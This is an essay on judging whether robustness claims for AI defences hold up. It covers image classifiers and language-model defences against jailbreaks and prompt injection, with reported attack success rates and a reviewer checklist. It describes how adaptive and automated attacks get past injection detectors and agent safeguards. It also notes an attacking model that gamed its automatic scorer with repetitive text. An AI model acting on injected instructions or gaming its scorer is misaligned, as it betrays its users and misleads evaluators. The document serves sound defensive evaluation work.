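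Checking for more signs helps, but less than the formula suggests, because real signs aren't independent. If they were, the absence of two signs of this strength would lower the chance of failure from 90% to 42%. But a single faulty wrapper probably caused several of the odd results in the Sabre paper, and authors who run one sanity check tend to run the others, so the second clean result adds less evidence than the first.

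### Sound defences that raise alarms

Less is known about the 30% in the example than about the other numbers, because so few defences have survived serious attack. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues shows that it isn't zero, since the adversarial training of Mądry's group doesn't meet every item on the guide's checklist.

One warning sign is testing a network only with the attack used to train it. Mądry's group trained their digit-recognition network with PGD, and the lowest white-box accuracy they reported for it also came from PGD. A strict reader could have counted this as a warning sign, but three years later AutoAttack lowered that accuracy by only about one percentage point.

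Many items in the guide apply only to some designs. The guide includes a curve of rejections against accuracy for defences that can refuse an input, and BPDA for defences with a part that has no usable gradient. A plain adversarially trained network needs neither, so a reader who counts missing items will unfairly mark it down. Older papers will also be marked down unfairly, since a paper from 2017 could not have used an attack published in 2020.

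Other signs also produce false alarms. For example, an unlimited attack failed on the model by Rebuffi and colleagues, and a new training loss in 2019 produced a large gain that was real.

### Broken defences that raised none

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, which provides a small but usable sample for estimating how often a sign misses a breakable defence. Only two of the thirteen papers lacked an adaptive attack, so a reviewer who looked for that sign alone would have missed eleven. A reviewer who looked only for missing code would have missed all thirteen.

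If a warning sign appears in only two of every thirteen papers whose defences fail, its absence is weak evidence that a defence will hold. Suppose that 90% of defences fail, and that the sign is the lack of an adaptive attack, which is also true of one in ten sound papers. A defence whose paper includes an adaptive attack then still has about an 89% chance of failing.

The absence of adaptive attacks would have been a poor predictor in 2017, because almost nobody used them and it would have flagged nearly every paper, sound or not. Signs also become less useful because authors read the same checklists as reviewers and can avoid the flaws listed. The 2019 guide predicted that the flaws common at the time would not remain the most common.

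Better-informed reading would have caught more than two of the papers, since Tramèr and colleagues noticed odd results in several. They found no clear red flags in the paper by Roth and colleagues, who tested their detector with attacks that overlooked the role of confidence. An omission like that need not produce odd results. Automated attacks are especially likely to miss such a weakness, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that skilled people still routinely get past language-model defences where automated attacks have failed.

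### When a reassuring sign misleads

Results that make a defence look more trustworthy can mislead too. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence loosely modelled on the small movements of the human eye. The defence turns each picture into four versions at different resolutions, adds noise and random shifts, and has one network classify them all together. It also takes a separate prediction from each of the network's layers. To combine these predictions, it rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then gives each class its third-highest score among the layers, so an attacker has to fool several layers at once.

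If someone attacks an ordinary network with no limit on the size of the change, the result usually looks like noise. Attacks on this network produced recognisable pictures, even when they started from plain grey. With changes of up to 128/255 allowed, a pear became two apples and a cloud became a snowy mountain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan generalised this into the hypothesis that a model whose attack images typically make sense to people will also be robust. The idea is appealing because, if an attacker can change the answer only by drawing a different object, a budget of 8/255 should rarely be enough.

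Without adversarial training, they reported accuracy under AutoAttack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench had 42.67% at the time.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) attacked the defence and found that it wasn't robust. The first version reported that accuracy fell from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. These figures were wrong because the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the previous round's output with a fresh budget of 8/255. The total change could therefore reach 160/255, which is large enough for the grey-image limit to apply. The corrected version, now titled *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reports 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

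The 62% starting point and the 72% headline figure come from different models. Zhang and colleagues attacked the 62% model, a simpler one from code that Fort had released as a demonstration. The 72% came from a combination of three networks, each already an ensemble of its own layers, and was measured on 128 images, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. A single such network scored 53%.

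*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documents the bug, which Fort found by trying to reproduce the attack while tracking the size of the changes. Zhang and Tramèr both acknowledged it promptly. Fort also ran his own attack, within the proper budget, on a stronger version of the defence and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. His description of the remaining robustness as "non-trivial" is fair, since an undefended network would have close to none. But 20% is less than half of the 48% in the original paper, so his result also supports the conclusion that the original claim was far too high.

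His other argument is that some successful attacks shouldn't count. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels, and the audience mostly chose the attacker's label, seeing a road where the original was a house. If that were common, the measured accuracy would be too low. But to bring accuracy from 14% back to 48%, the attacks would have to change what people see in about a third of all test images, and two images with a restricted choice of answers can't show that.

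The readable pictures were misleading because they show where one attack ended up with 16 times the usual perturbation budget. Robust accuracy depends on every image within 8/255 of the original, including noisy ones that the attack never found. When gradients are masked, an attack can miss those images and still reach a readable picture much further out.

The original paper also contains a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Fort and Lakshminarayanan got equally readable pictures from ordinary pre-trained classifiers, which are not robust at all, just by building the attacker's change out of several resolutions and adding random shifts and noise during the search. The defence also has multiple resolutions, shifts and noise built in, and these may well make the attack images readable whether or not the network is robust.

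Other results in the paper also suggested that the defence would be broken. The paper reports that the layer supplying the third-highest score keeps changing during an attack, which resembles the shifting that made k-WTA's gradients useless. The method also beat the CIFAR-100 record after a few passes of ordinary training.

The main results table also contains a contradiction. Beside each headline accuracy it lists the accuracies under the two attacks in AutoAttack's randomised version, and both are lower than the headline. On CIFAR-100 the headline is 48.16% and the lower of the two is 37.32%, so the robust accuracy can be no higher than 37.32%. The paper describes its headline measure as the accuracy when the attacked images are fed back to the network, so fresh noise probably led the network to classify some of them correctly the second time. The lower figure puts the defence five points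 below the previous record, which the headline figure had exceeded by five points.

These signs are easy to pick out in hindsight, but a reader who gave more weight to the contradiction in the table than to the attractive pictures would have been right to doubt the defence.

### Which signs deserve the most weight

One way to rank the signs is by their likelihood ratio. A sign is strong when sound defences almost never show it, even if few broken ones do.

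| Sign | What it establishes | How it could still be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| A logically impossible result | The reported number is false | The reader has misread the plot or the budget |
| Results that contradict each other | At least one attack missed adversarial examples | The gap is within chance, or one attack was badly tuned |
| A missing test | Nobody has ruled out a particular failure | The test doesn't apply, or didn't exist yet |
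| An implausibly good result | The result conflicts with what others have achieved | The advance is real |

If the reader has understood the perturbation budget correctly, an accuracy of 60% on MNIST at ε = 0.5 means the evaluation is wrong. A contradiction between attack results is almost as strong a sign of a faulty evaluation if the gap is large. When a black-box attack lowers accuracy by 20 points more than a white-box attack on 1,000 images, the white-box attack has failed and its result can't support the claim of robustness, though the defence might still be fairly robust.

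The last two rows overlap, and their order is debatable because omissions and implausible results both vary in seriousness. If a defence is designed to make gradients useless and the paper includes no strong gradient-free attack, the central claim is untested, which should worry a reader more than a result that beats the record by two points. Missing code is a much weaker sign. Some detectors had seemed too good, but the suspicion was vague until Tramèr argued that a robust detector implies a robust classifier, which gave their claims a specific and very unlikely consequence. In general, though, an omission gives a reader more to go on than an implausible number, because it shows which experiment could settle the matter.

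The checklist by Carlini and colleagues sorts its items into three tiers by how much damage a flaw can do and how many papers the item applies to. Releasing code and trained models is in the top tier, along with adaptive attacks. This ranking makes sense as advice to authors, because other people need the code to find mistakes, but it would be a poor guide to which papers are wrong.

The strongest signs are the rarest, because few papers plot results at a budget where the grey-image argument applies, and careful authors remove contradictions before submitting. Weak signs are common, but they hardly change the probability of failure when most defences fail anyway. Starting from 90%, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability to 93%, and one with a ratio of 20 raises it to 99.4%. That difference is small, but a reader who finds an impossible number can reject it immediately.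 If the paper shows only a weak sign, somebody still has to build the attack.

### Measuring it properly

The four re-evaluations looked for breaks and then explained them, but none was designed to measure how well the signs predict a break. Surveys of evaluation practice don't establish this either. *SoK* (2025), a survey of backdoor defences, finds outdated attacks, easy datasets and weak threat models across that literature, and concludes that current practice may substantially overestimate how well the defences work. To know how well an outdated attack predicts failure, one would also need to know how often outdated attacks are used in papers whose defence holds.

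A study of how well the signs predict a break would start with a random sample of defence papers. It could draw the sample from the 1,652 candidates that Carlini and colleagues found, after removing the papers that don't propose a defence. Readers who don't know which defences have been broken would score each paper for the signs, using only the paper. A separate team, without seeing the scores, would then spend a fixed amount of effort attacking every defence and publish all the results, including failed attacks. Both teams would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a break, because ME-Net's drop from 50% to 32% would be a break under some rules and only an overestimate under others.

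The first obstacle to testing how well the signs predict breaks would be getting the defences' code to run. Carlini and colleagues managed this for fewer than a quarter of the defences they tried. Dropping the rest would bias the sample towards defences with tidy code, and re-implementing them would take far longer than attacking them.

The sample would also have to be large, because sound defences are scarce. If 10% of defences are sound, a random sample of 100 papers contains about ten of them. If three of those ten showed a sign, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of 28 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 80 sound defences, and so about 800 papers. It would take less work to compare known breaks with defences that have survived years of attack. This would give hit rates and false-alarm rates but no base rate, and it would be hard to find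 expert readers who don't already know the famous cases.

Language-model agents might make 800 attacks practical. The agents that Carlini and colleagues tested in early 2025 failed against most real research code, and the team cautions that even the successes aren't definitive breaks, because the researchers may have run some defences with poor settings. Models have improved a great deal since then. But an attacker that misses breaks would still distort the results, because any flawed defence it failed to break would count as sound, and any warning signs in the defence's paper would count as false alarms.

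## Do the same signs hold for language-model defences?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, where the attacker changes pixels and people agree on the right answer. Defences for language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that the model reads while working for somebody else, and the model follows them. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents (models that can use tools), because an agent may send the attacker a file that its user never asked it to send.

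### Signs that disappear with text

The strongest sign in image papers was an accuracy too high to be possible, and language-model papers have no equivalent. The grey-image argument needs a perturbation budget, and researchers have not agreed on one for text. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that researchers nearly always let the attacker write anything, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt was. Even then, a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, so no reported rate is too low to be possible.

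Comparing white-box with black-box attacks is also less informative for language models. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and an attacker can't change a token slightly as they could a pixel's brightness. The gradient is therefore only a rough guide to which replacement token would help. The best-known gradient attack on text, GCG, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to improve a string of 20 tokens. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues call gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend attacks that edit the text directly. If an attack that sees only the model's answers beats GCG, the defence may be masking the model's gradients, but GCG's weakness would explain the result equally well.

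Some comparisons still work as warning signs, since an adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, a defence that checks each of an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The team's handwritten adaptive attack succeeded less often against Progent than the fixed attacks did, at 2.6%.

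Narisetty and colleagues claim only that Progent held in one small test, with a weak model and a single attack template. They are right to be cautious, because their adapted attack did no better than the attacks that ignored the defence. A stronger attacker might also fail, since fixed rules are harder to manipulate than a model, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

### Old attacks on new defences

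Many papers test a defence on a fixed list of attack prompts that worked on an earlier model. Those prompts predate the defence, so they can't have been designed to get past it. Researchers do the same with defences meant to protect a model from attackers who retrain it. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 of these defences and found that researchers had tested them largely against fixed attacks not adapted to the defence.

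Nasr and colleagues measured how much this matters by attacking twelve defences, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. They used gradient attacks, attacks written by a model trained through reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model keeps revising earlier attempts, and a competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence they picked the methods they thought most likely to work. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

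Eight of the twelve defences protect agents against prompt injection. The table shows six of them, and MELON, on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rates are shares of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column is AgentDojo's measure of usefulness, the share of users' tasks that the agent completes.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Search | Tasks completed |
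|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request at the end | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Detects injections | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares | 0% | 89% | 58% |
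| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect when tested only on the fixed attack. PIGuard was the least affected by the search, but it cut the number of tasks the agent completed by about half. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors' small gains would remain if they were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

A fixed test can be worthless if the model already resists the attack without a defence. On undefended GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack succeeded in 0% of scenarios, while the search succeeded in 75%. Any defence added to that model would also have scored 0% on the fixed attack, and readers could have seen why only if the paper reported results for the undefended model. Against Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time on a model already trained to resist injections, but 28% of the time on Gemini, compared with 30% without the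 defence.

AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded against that specially trained model, MetaSecAlign, 2% of the time, while the search succeeded 96% of the time. The attacks written with reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two other defences that rely on training. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with those of adversarial training on weak or precomputed image attacks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks.

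These percentages aren't comparable across defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept the benchmark from each original paper. An attack on RPO succeeded if the model produced harmful text, an attack on StruQ if the model printed a chosen phrase, and an attack on MetaSecAlign if an agent took an action. Even within the table, gaps of a few points mean little with 80 scenarios.

### Secrets the attacker is assumed not to know

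Some language-model defences depend on a secret, like AI-Guardian, the image defence with the hidden trigger. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a different request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't have caused it, so MELON attributes the action to the material the agent was reading. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second request.

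The search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama-3.3 70B when the attacker was not told how MELON works, and in 95% when the attacker had MELON's paper and code. Keeping MELON's design secret had therefore given little protection.

Data Sentinel gives a separate detector model a secret key to repeat and treats a failure to repeat it as evidence that the input contains an injection. Its paper reported that the detector missed almost no attacks in tests that included GCG and some attacks the paper called adaptive. The reinforcement-learning attack got past the detector in every case. A reader can check for this weakness by asking whether the defence would still work against an attacker who had read the paper, as a real attacker may have after publication.

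### Graders that make mistakes

Researchers can check whether an image classifier mislabelled a 7 by comparing two labels, but deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful requires judgement, which they often leave to another language model. According to Rando and colleagues, these automatic judges are less reliable than people, and attackers can fool them. Many of these judges also count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful.

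That last mistake makes a defence look worse than it is, but a judge can also make one look better. Suppose an attack gets 100 harmful answers out of a model, and the defence's output filter detects and blocks 80 of them. If the paper's judge is a similar model that misses the same kinds of harmful answer, it will classify the other 20 as harmless, and the paper will report a success rate of 0% instead of 20%. Rando and colleagues warn that a filter resembling the judge can score almost perfectly in this way. Readers should therefore check whether the defence and the judge are the same model or were trained on similar data.

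An automatic score can also mislead attackers who optimise against it. In the tests on StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score with repetitive text that showed nothing about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the human competition, AgentDojo's automatic checks sometimes gave the wrong result, and human judges had to settle appeals.

The other way to get a misleading score is to leave out how often the model refuses harmless requests. Robust accuracy for image detectors included a penalty for rejecting unaltered inputs, but attack success rates include no such penalty. A paper that gives only the attack success rate therefore omits these refusals, and the table above shows how large the omission can be. They are harder to measure than clean accuracy because people use language models for an open-ended range of tasks.

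### People against automated search

A short program finds adversarial examples for image classifiers far better than any person could, but people have so far been better than automated search at attacking language models. The human competition and the automated search overlapped on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

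The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The gap was smaller for individuals. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Even so, the automated search missed attacks on about three in ten scenarios, so a paper that reports only automated attacks may have missed many too.

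The share of human submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. With PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of the submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. PromptGuard probably didn't help the attackers, because competitors varied greatly in skill and some sent the same idea many times. With MELON, the share fell from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini, but a determined attacker needs only one successful injection, and the competitors found 69 against MELON in total.

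### A second meaning of "adaptive"

Papers on language models use "adaptive" for attacks designed against a particular defence, but often also for attacks that revise their text after each response. The second kind doesn't require any knowledge of the defence.

*The Model Knows Better* (2026), which proposes a defence for groups of medical models that work together, separately tests attackers that know about the defence and attackers that learn from the system's answers. Three attacks written with knowledge of the defence succeeded in 19–52% of cases without the defence and 3–14% with it. Another attacker, which learned from the system's answers but was not told about the defence, succeeded in 54–84% of cases without the defence and 27–35% with it. An attacker with both abilities would probably do better than either. The paper deserves credit for reporting the second test, which makes its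 defence look much weaker than the first does.

In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) defend a model that looks up documents before it answers, in case somebody has planted false ones. Their three layers of checks cut the success rate of a known attack from 79% to 1%. A paper reporting only that test would have been truthful, but they also adapted the planted documents to the first layer, which then let all 500 through. This attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. The other two layers didn't help because they relied on the same planted documents. The last layer compares answers from three different models, and at one point their agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time.

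An attack can also be adaptive in both senses but still get too few tries. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defence, but for at most 10 rounds. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. A limit of 10 queries would have missed more than half of the successes in every case. Attacks through images on web pages may need fewer rounds, but a paper should show that the success rate has levelled off before the limit.

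Later tests by other researchers also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but disagree on how much more often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. MELON, PIGuard and MetaSecAlign had low rates under fixed attacks and rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had measured well over 50% for all three on most models, so either the later attacks were weaker or the difference in models affected the results.

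*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran an automated attacker for hundreds of rounds against nine set-ups meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That is a strong result against this attacker, but the attempts are far from independent because they all came from one program. Leaks were also unusually easy to check for, because the defender knew exactly what the secrets were.

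### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. It computes one score for toxic content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its paper reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, even for versions of GCG designed to lower the toxicity score and raise the jailbreak score.

A reader could have found the flaw in that test from the rule for flagging prompts. A prompt escapes the detector if either score is low, so the attacker gains nothing by raising the other. The attack was partly optimising the wrong objective, much like the attacks with faulty loss functions in the image papers of 2020.

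*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) corrected the objective. Its attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. Against the full system, which also tries to repair the model's response, its success rate was 30.7%. Recalibrating the detector with more examples didn't stop the attack.

They then built a replacement that takes 15 measurements from several of the model's layers and flags any prompt whose pattern is unusual. It separated their own attack from other prompts with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That score is weak evidence of how the detector would do against attacks designed to lower it. Narisetty and colleagues cite a detector called Attention Tracker that scored 1.00 on standard benchmarks, missed 69% of the attacks on another benchmark, and missed all of them once the attacker adapted.

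Derya and Sunar therefore attacked their replacement too, with full knowledge of how it works, and succeeded 7% of the time using 13 times as much computation. This is much better evidence than the 0.99, but it comes from the defence's own inventors, who planned to release their code only after peer review. They also cite work that defeated similar detectors. The extra computation is only limited reassurance, since Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't provide real computational security if a day on a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it.

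### What developers report

Developers of commercial models know their own systems best, and outsiders often can't check their figures. Rando and colleagues note that companies update models without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system. Attack code is also scarce. According to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, most teams with adaptive attacks keep the code or the attacking model private because of legitimate worries about misuse, which didn't apply to altered digits. Missing attack code is therefore an even weaker sign of a faulty evaluation here than missing defence code was for images, although it leaves the same gap in the evidence.

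The most useful figures from developers show how an attacker's success rate grows with repeated attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic reported results against an adaptive attacker trying to inject instructions into a coding agent. Narisetty and colleagues quote the success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The last rate is about 13 times the first, so reporting only the first would have made the model look much more resistant.

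As with random image defences, the success rate for one attempt is not enough to calculate the rate after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, well above the measured rates.

Other figures come from replayed attacks. Entrants in the Gray Swan Arena, a public competition, wrote injections that worked on leading models of the time. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, citing their company's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, write that these attacks now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. Skilled people wrote the attacks, but replaying them on a newer model still tests it only against a fixed list.

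Kurakin and colleagues then built an attacker from 16 cooperating agents and ran it on 100 new scenarios. In each, the attacker tried to make the model take a harmless but irrelevant action, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger. A program compared the model's action with the intended one, so no judge was needed. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios each attacker broke on two of Google's models.

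| Attacking model | Queries allowed | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 27 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90 | 34 |

Anyone who tested Argon with only the three weaker attackers would have reported perfect robustness. The team switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model, so the deployed product may be harder to attack.

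The same experiment is some evidence against Rando and colleagues' argument that newer models have improved against average attacks but barely against the worst ones. Under the strongest attacker and the full number of queries, the older Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1 of 100 scenarios, and Argon resisted in 66.

Even 66 is an upper limit, because the attacker in the main test of Argon couldn't carry what it learned from one scenario into the next. When the team gave the same attacker that ability in another test, on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the number of scenarios that the model resisted for 150 queries fell from 34 to 5.

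## How can reviewers catch these signs before publication?

Researchers usually break a defence after a conference has accepted it, but reviewers could often have spotted the problem from numbers in the paper, as with AI-Guardian and Sabre.

### Why faulty papers get through

For these two papers, Carlini blames the reviewers' lack of ability or time. He has some sympathy for them, since they are volunteers and often receive a stack of papers just after spending two months on a submission of their own.

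Carlini also guesses that people don't realise how hard these defences are to build. If someone asked him to review a proof that P = NP, a famous open problem outside his field, he would know to call in an expert. People don't seem to be as cautious about claims of high robustness.

The way reviewers judge results probably encourages weak testing. Papers tend to print the best number in each table in bold, and a new defence is more likely to have that number if it is tested against a weak attack. The CIFAR-10 defence whose robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93% under AutoAttack would have scored below plain adversarial training if its authors had used an attack that strong, and they might have had no paper. Thorough testing can therefore make a defence harder to publish.

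Later work corrects only some of the mistakes that reviewers miss. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues count one paper that re-evaluates earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones. One re-evaluation can cover ten or more defences, so the shortfall is smaller than this ratio suggests. Carlini thinks hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could now do this work, and he is surprised that so few try. He has offered to buy dinner for anyone who beats him to breaking a defence newly accepted at one of four leading security conferences.

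### A reading order for non-specialists

A reviewer can check the parts of a paper in the order below without writing any attack code. The authors would run the requested experiments during the rebuttal, the short period when they respond to reviews.

Published training times give a rough idea of the computing time needed. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, trained a large CIFAR-10 network on one consumer graphics card. A pass over the 50,000 training images, with ten attack steps and one training step for each, took about 1,310 seconds, or roughly 400 gradients a second. The estimates below use that rate. Newer cards are faster, but a defence that runs a diffusion model on every image is far slower.

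Reviewers should first check that the threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge. A paper shouldn't be accepted if it assumes an attacker who is unaware of the defence, or if an outsider couldn't tell whether a given attack counts. If the defence depends on a secret, Carlini and colleagues say the secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions, but AI-Guardian's fixed trigger, which Carlini extracted with queries, does not. Authors can rewrite the threat model in a paragraph, and repeating their main attack with the secret revealed takes as much work as running it the first time.

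Next, reviewers should check that the plot shows accuracy falling to near zero as the perturbation budget grows. They should not accept a paper that reports MNIST accuracy above 11.35% at ε = 0.5, or a curve that rises or levels off well above zero, until its authors have found the mistake. High accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm change of 0.2 is also suspicious, because the guide says a change that large already makes most images unrecognisable. Many plots end at the claimed budget. Extending a plot to cover ten budgets, with 100 attack steps on 1,000 images at each, takes a million gradients, or about 40 minutes, and testing the plain grey picture takes a single query.

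Reviewers can check the results table for any attack that does worse than a more restricted one. If PGD does much worse than FGSM or a black-box attack, the reviewer should not accept the main robustness figure until the authors explain or fix the PGD attack. Running PGD for 2,000 steps on 1,000 images takes about an hour and a half. A black-box attack that makes 100,000 queries on each of 100 images needs ten million queries, which takes less than seven hours because a query takes less compute than a gradient. The authors should also combine their attacks by counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, which requires only their saved results.

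Reviewers can ask which part of the adaptive attack deals with each part of the defence. If the attack leaves a part of the defence unaddressed, the central claim is untested and the paper isn't ready. Designing an attack that covers every part can take days or weeks of skilled work, so the authors may have to withdraw and resubmit.

If the paper does include an adaptive attack, the guide suggests quick ways to check it. The authors can remove the components meant to provide security and attack what remains, or fix the random numbers in a randomised defence. The attack should succeed in both cases. If it fails on the unprotected network, its failure on the protected one isn't evidence that the defence works. The authors can also try a newly invented attack on an older defence that is known to fail. Each of these tests takes about four minutes with 100 steps on 1,000 images.

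Reviewers should compare the paper's baselines with the best published score for the same dataset and budget, and check that the authors ran the same attacks on the baseline and the defence. If an adversarially trained baseline scores a third of its published accuracy, as Sabre's did, reviewers should hold the paper back until the authors replace the baseline. The authors can usually download a trained baseline and attack it in minutes. Training one from scratch at the rate above would take about 36 hours for 100 passes through the data, so reviewers should ask for that only if no trained model exists.

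Reviewers can check the code last. The guide recommends releasing the trained model used in the paper, installation instructions, and a one-line script that classifies an image with the full defence. If the code is missing, a reviewer should ask for an anonymous copy before drawing conclusions. If the code includes a component that the paper never mentions, the reviewer has reason to stop, because the paper describes a different defence. A reviewer who can't spend hours installing software can still ask for the adversarial images. A short script can check in seconds that 1,000 of them lie within the perturbation budget and get the labels the authors reported.

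Papers on language models need different experiments, one of which is now available as a ready-made tool. *AutoDojo* (2026) automatically adapts prompt injections to the defence under test. It examined ten defences, five of which had kept a fixed attack's success rate close to zero on a small agent. Of those five, only Progent withstood the adapted attacks.

Authors don't always report this kind of test when it fails. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, tried AutoDojo on one benchmark but left the results out of its reported adaptive tests because the attacks were little stronger than the original ones. The paper discloses this and warns that the finding applies only to that attack and that model. A reviewer should still ask for the numbers, because the small improvement could mean a strong defence or a badly adapted attack.

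### The 2019 checklist and how it becomes a formality

Most of these questions come from the checklist in the 2019 guide. Carlini and colleagues dated it 18 February 2019 and meant it as a living document, with its source text online so that other researchers could improve it. It has 25 main items in three tiers:

| Tier | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Common severe flaws | 9 | Threat model, adaptive attacks, released code, accuracy-against-budget curve |
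| Common pitfalls | 9 | Gradient-free attacks, averaging over randomness, convergence |
| Special cases | 7 | Provable bounds, random noise, removing parts of the defence |

An error in the first tier can invalidate the whole robustness claim. The items in the second tier are just as important when they apply, but some of them don't apply to large groups of defences. The third tier applies to even fewer papers.

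In the first item of their checklist, Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow the list mindlessly. They describe the items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and ask people not to use them to decide whether an evaluation is good enough. They included each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several real evaluations, but a new defence can fail in a way the list doesn't cover.

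Jiang and colleagues went through the list item by item but left some of it unanswered. Their method speeds up adversarial training by teaching a second network to produce the attacks instead of running PGD on each image. In an appendix, they argue that their evaluation is trustworthy because they verified "all items" in the guide. Under "Adaptive attacks" they wrote only "We used CW, PGM, and L2L attacker attack." The first two are standard attacks (PGM is their name for PGD). For the threat model, they wrote that the model has no detector, no denoiser and no masked gradients, but nothing about the attacker's goals, knowledge or limits. They gave no answer to the item on releasing code.

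The evaluation is better than these answers suggest. The main text gives a budget of 0.031 and a white-box attacker, and according to a footnote, the code will be released after acceptance. The finished classifier is an ordinary network with nothing added, so an attack has little to adapt to and PGD is a natural choice. The third attack listed, a learned one, is specific to the paper's method. PGD with an unlimited budget succeeded every time, and 100,000 random changes per image did little damage. The best network trained this way kept 52.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, which is believable.

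Another table in the same paper deserves much more suspicion. Jiang and colleagues also combined their method with a different form of adversarial training, which alters the labels as well as the images, and reported 73.46% accuracy under their strongest attack. In March 2020, when the paper appeared, the best score on RobustBench was 59.53%, and six years later the record was 73.71%. Accuracy also differed between attacks. It was 79.20% under 100 steps of PGD, almost six points higher than under 100 steps of CW.

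Under the guide, authors should explain results that contradict earlier work, but the appendix does not cover these numbers, and the plots it cites come from the first version of the method. A reviewer who only checked off the items in the appendix would have found nothing wrong, but comparing the table with other papers would have given them good reason to ask for more attacks. The table shows only that the high score needed a harder test, so the score may still be real.

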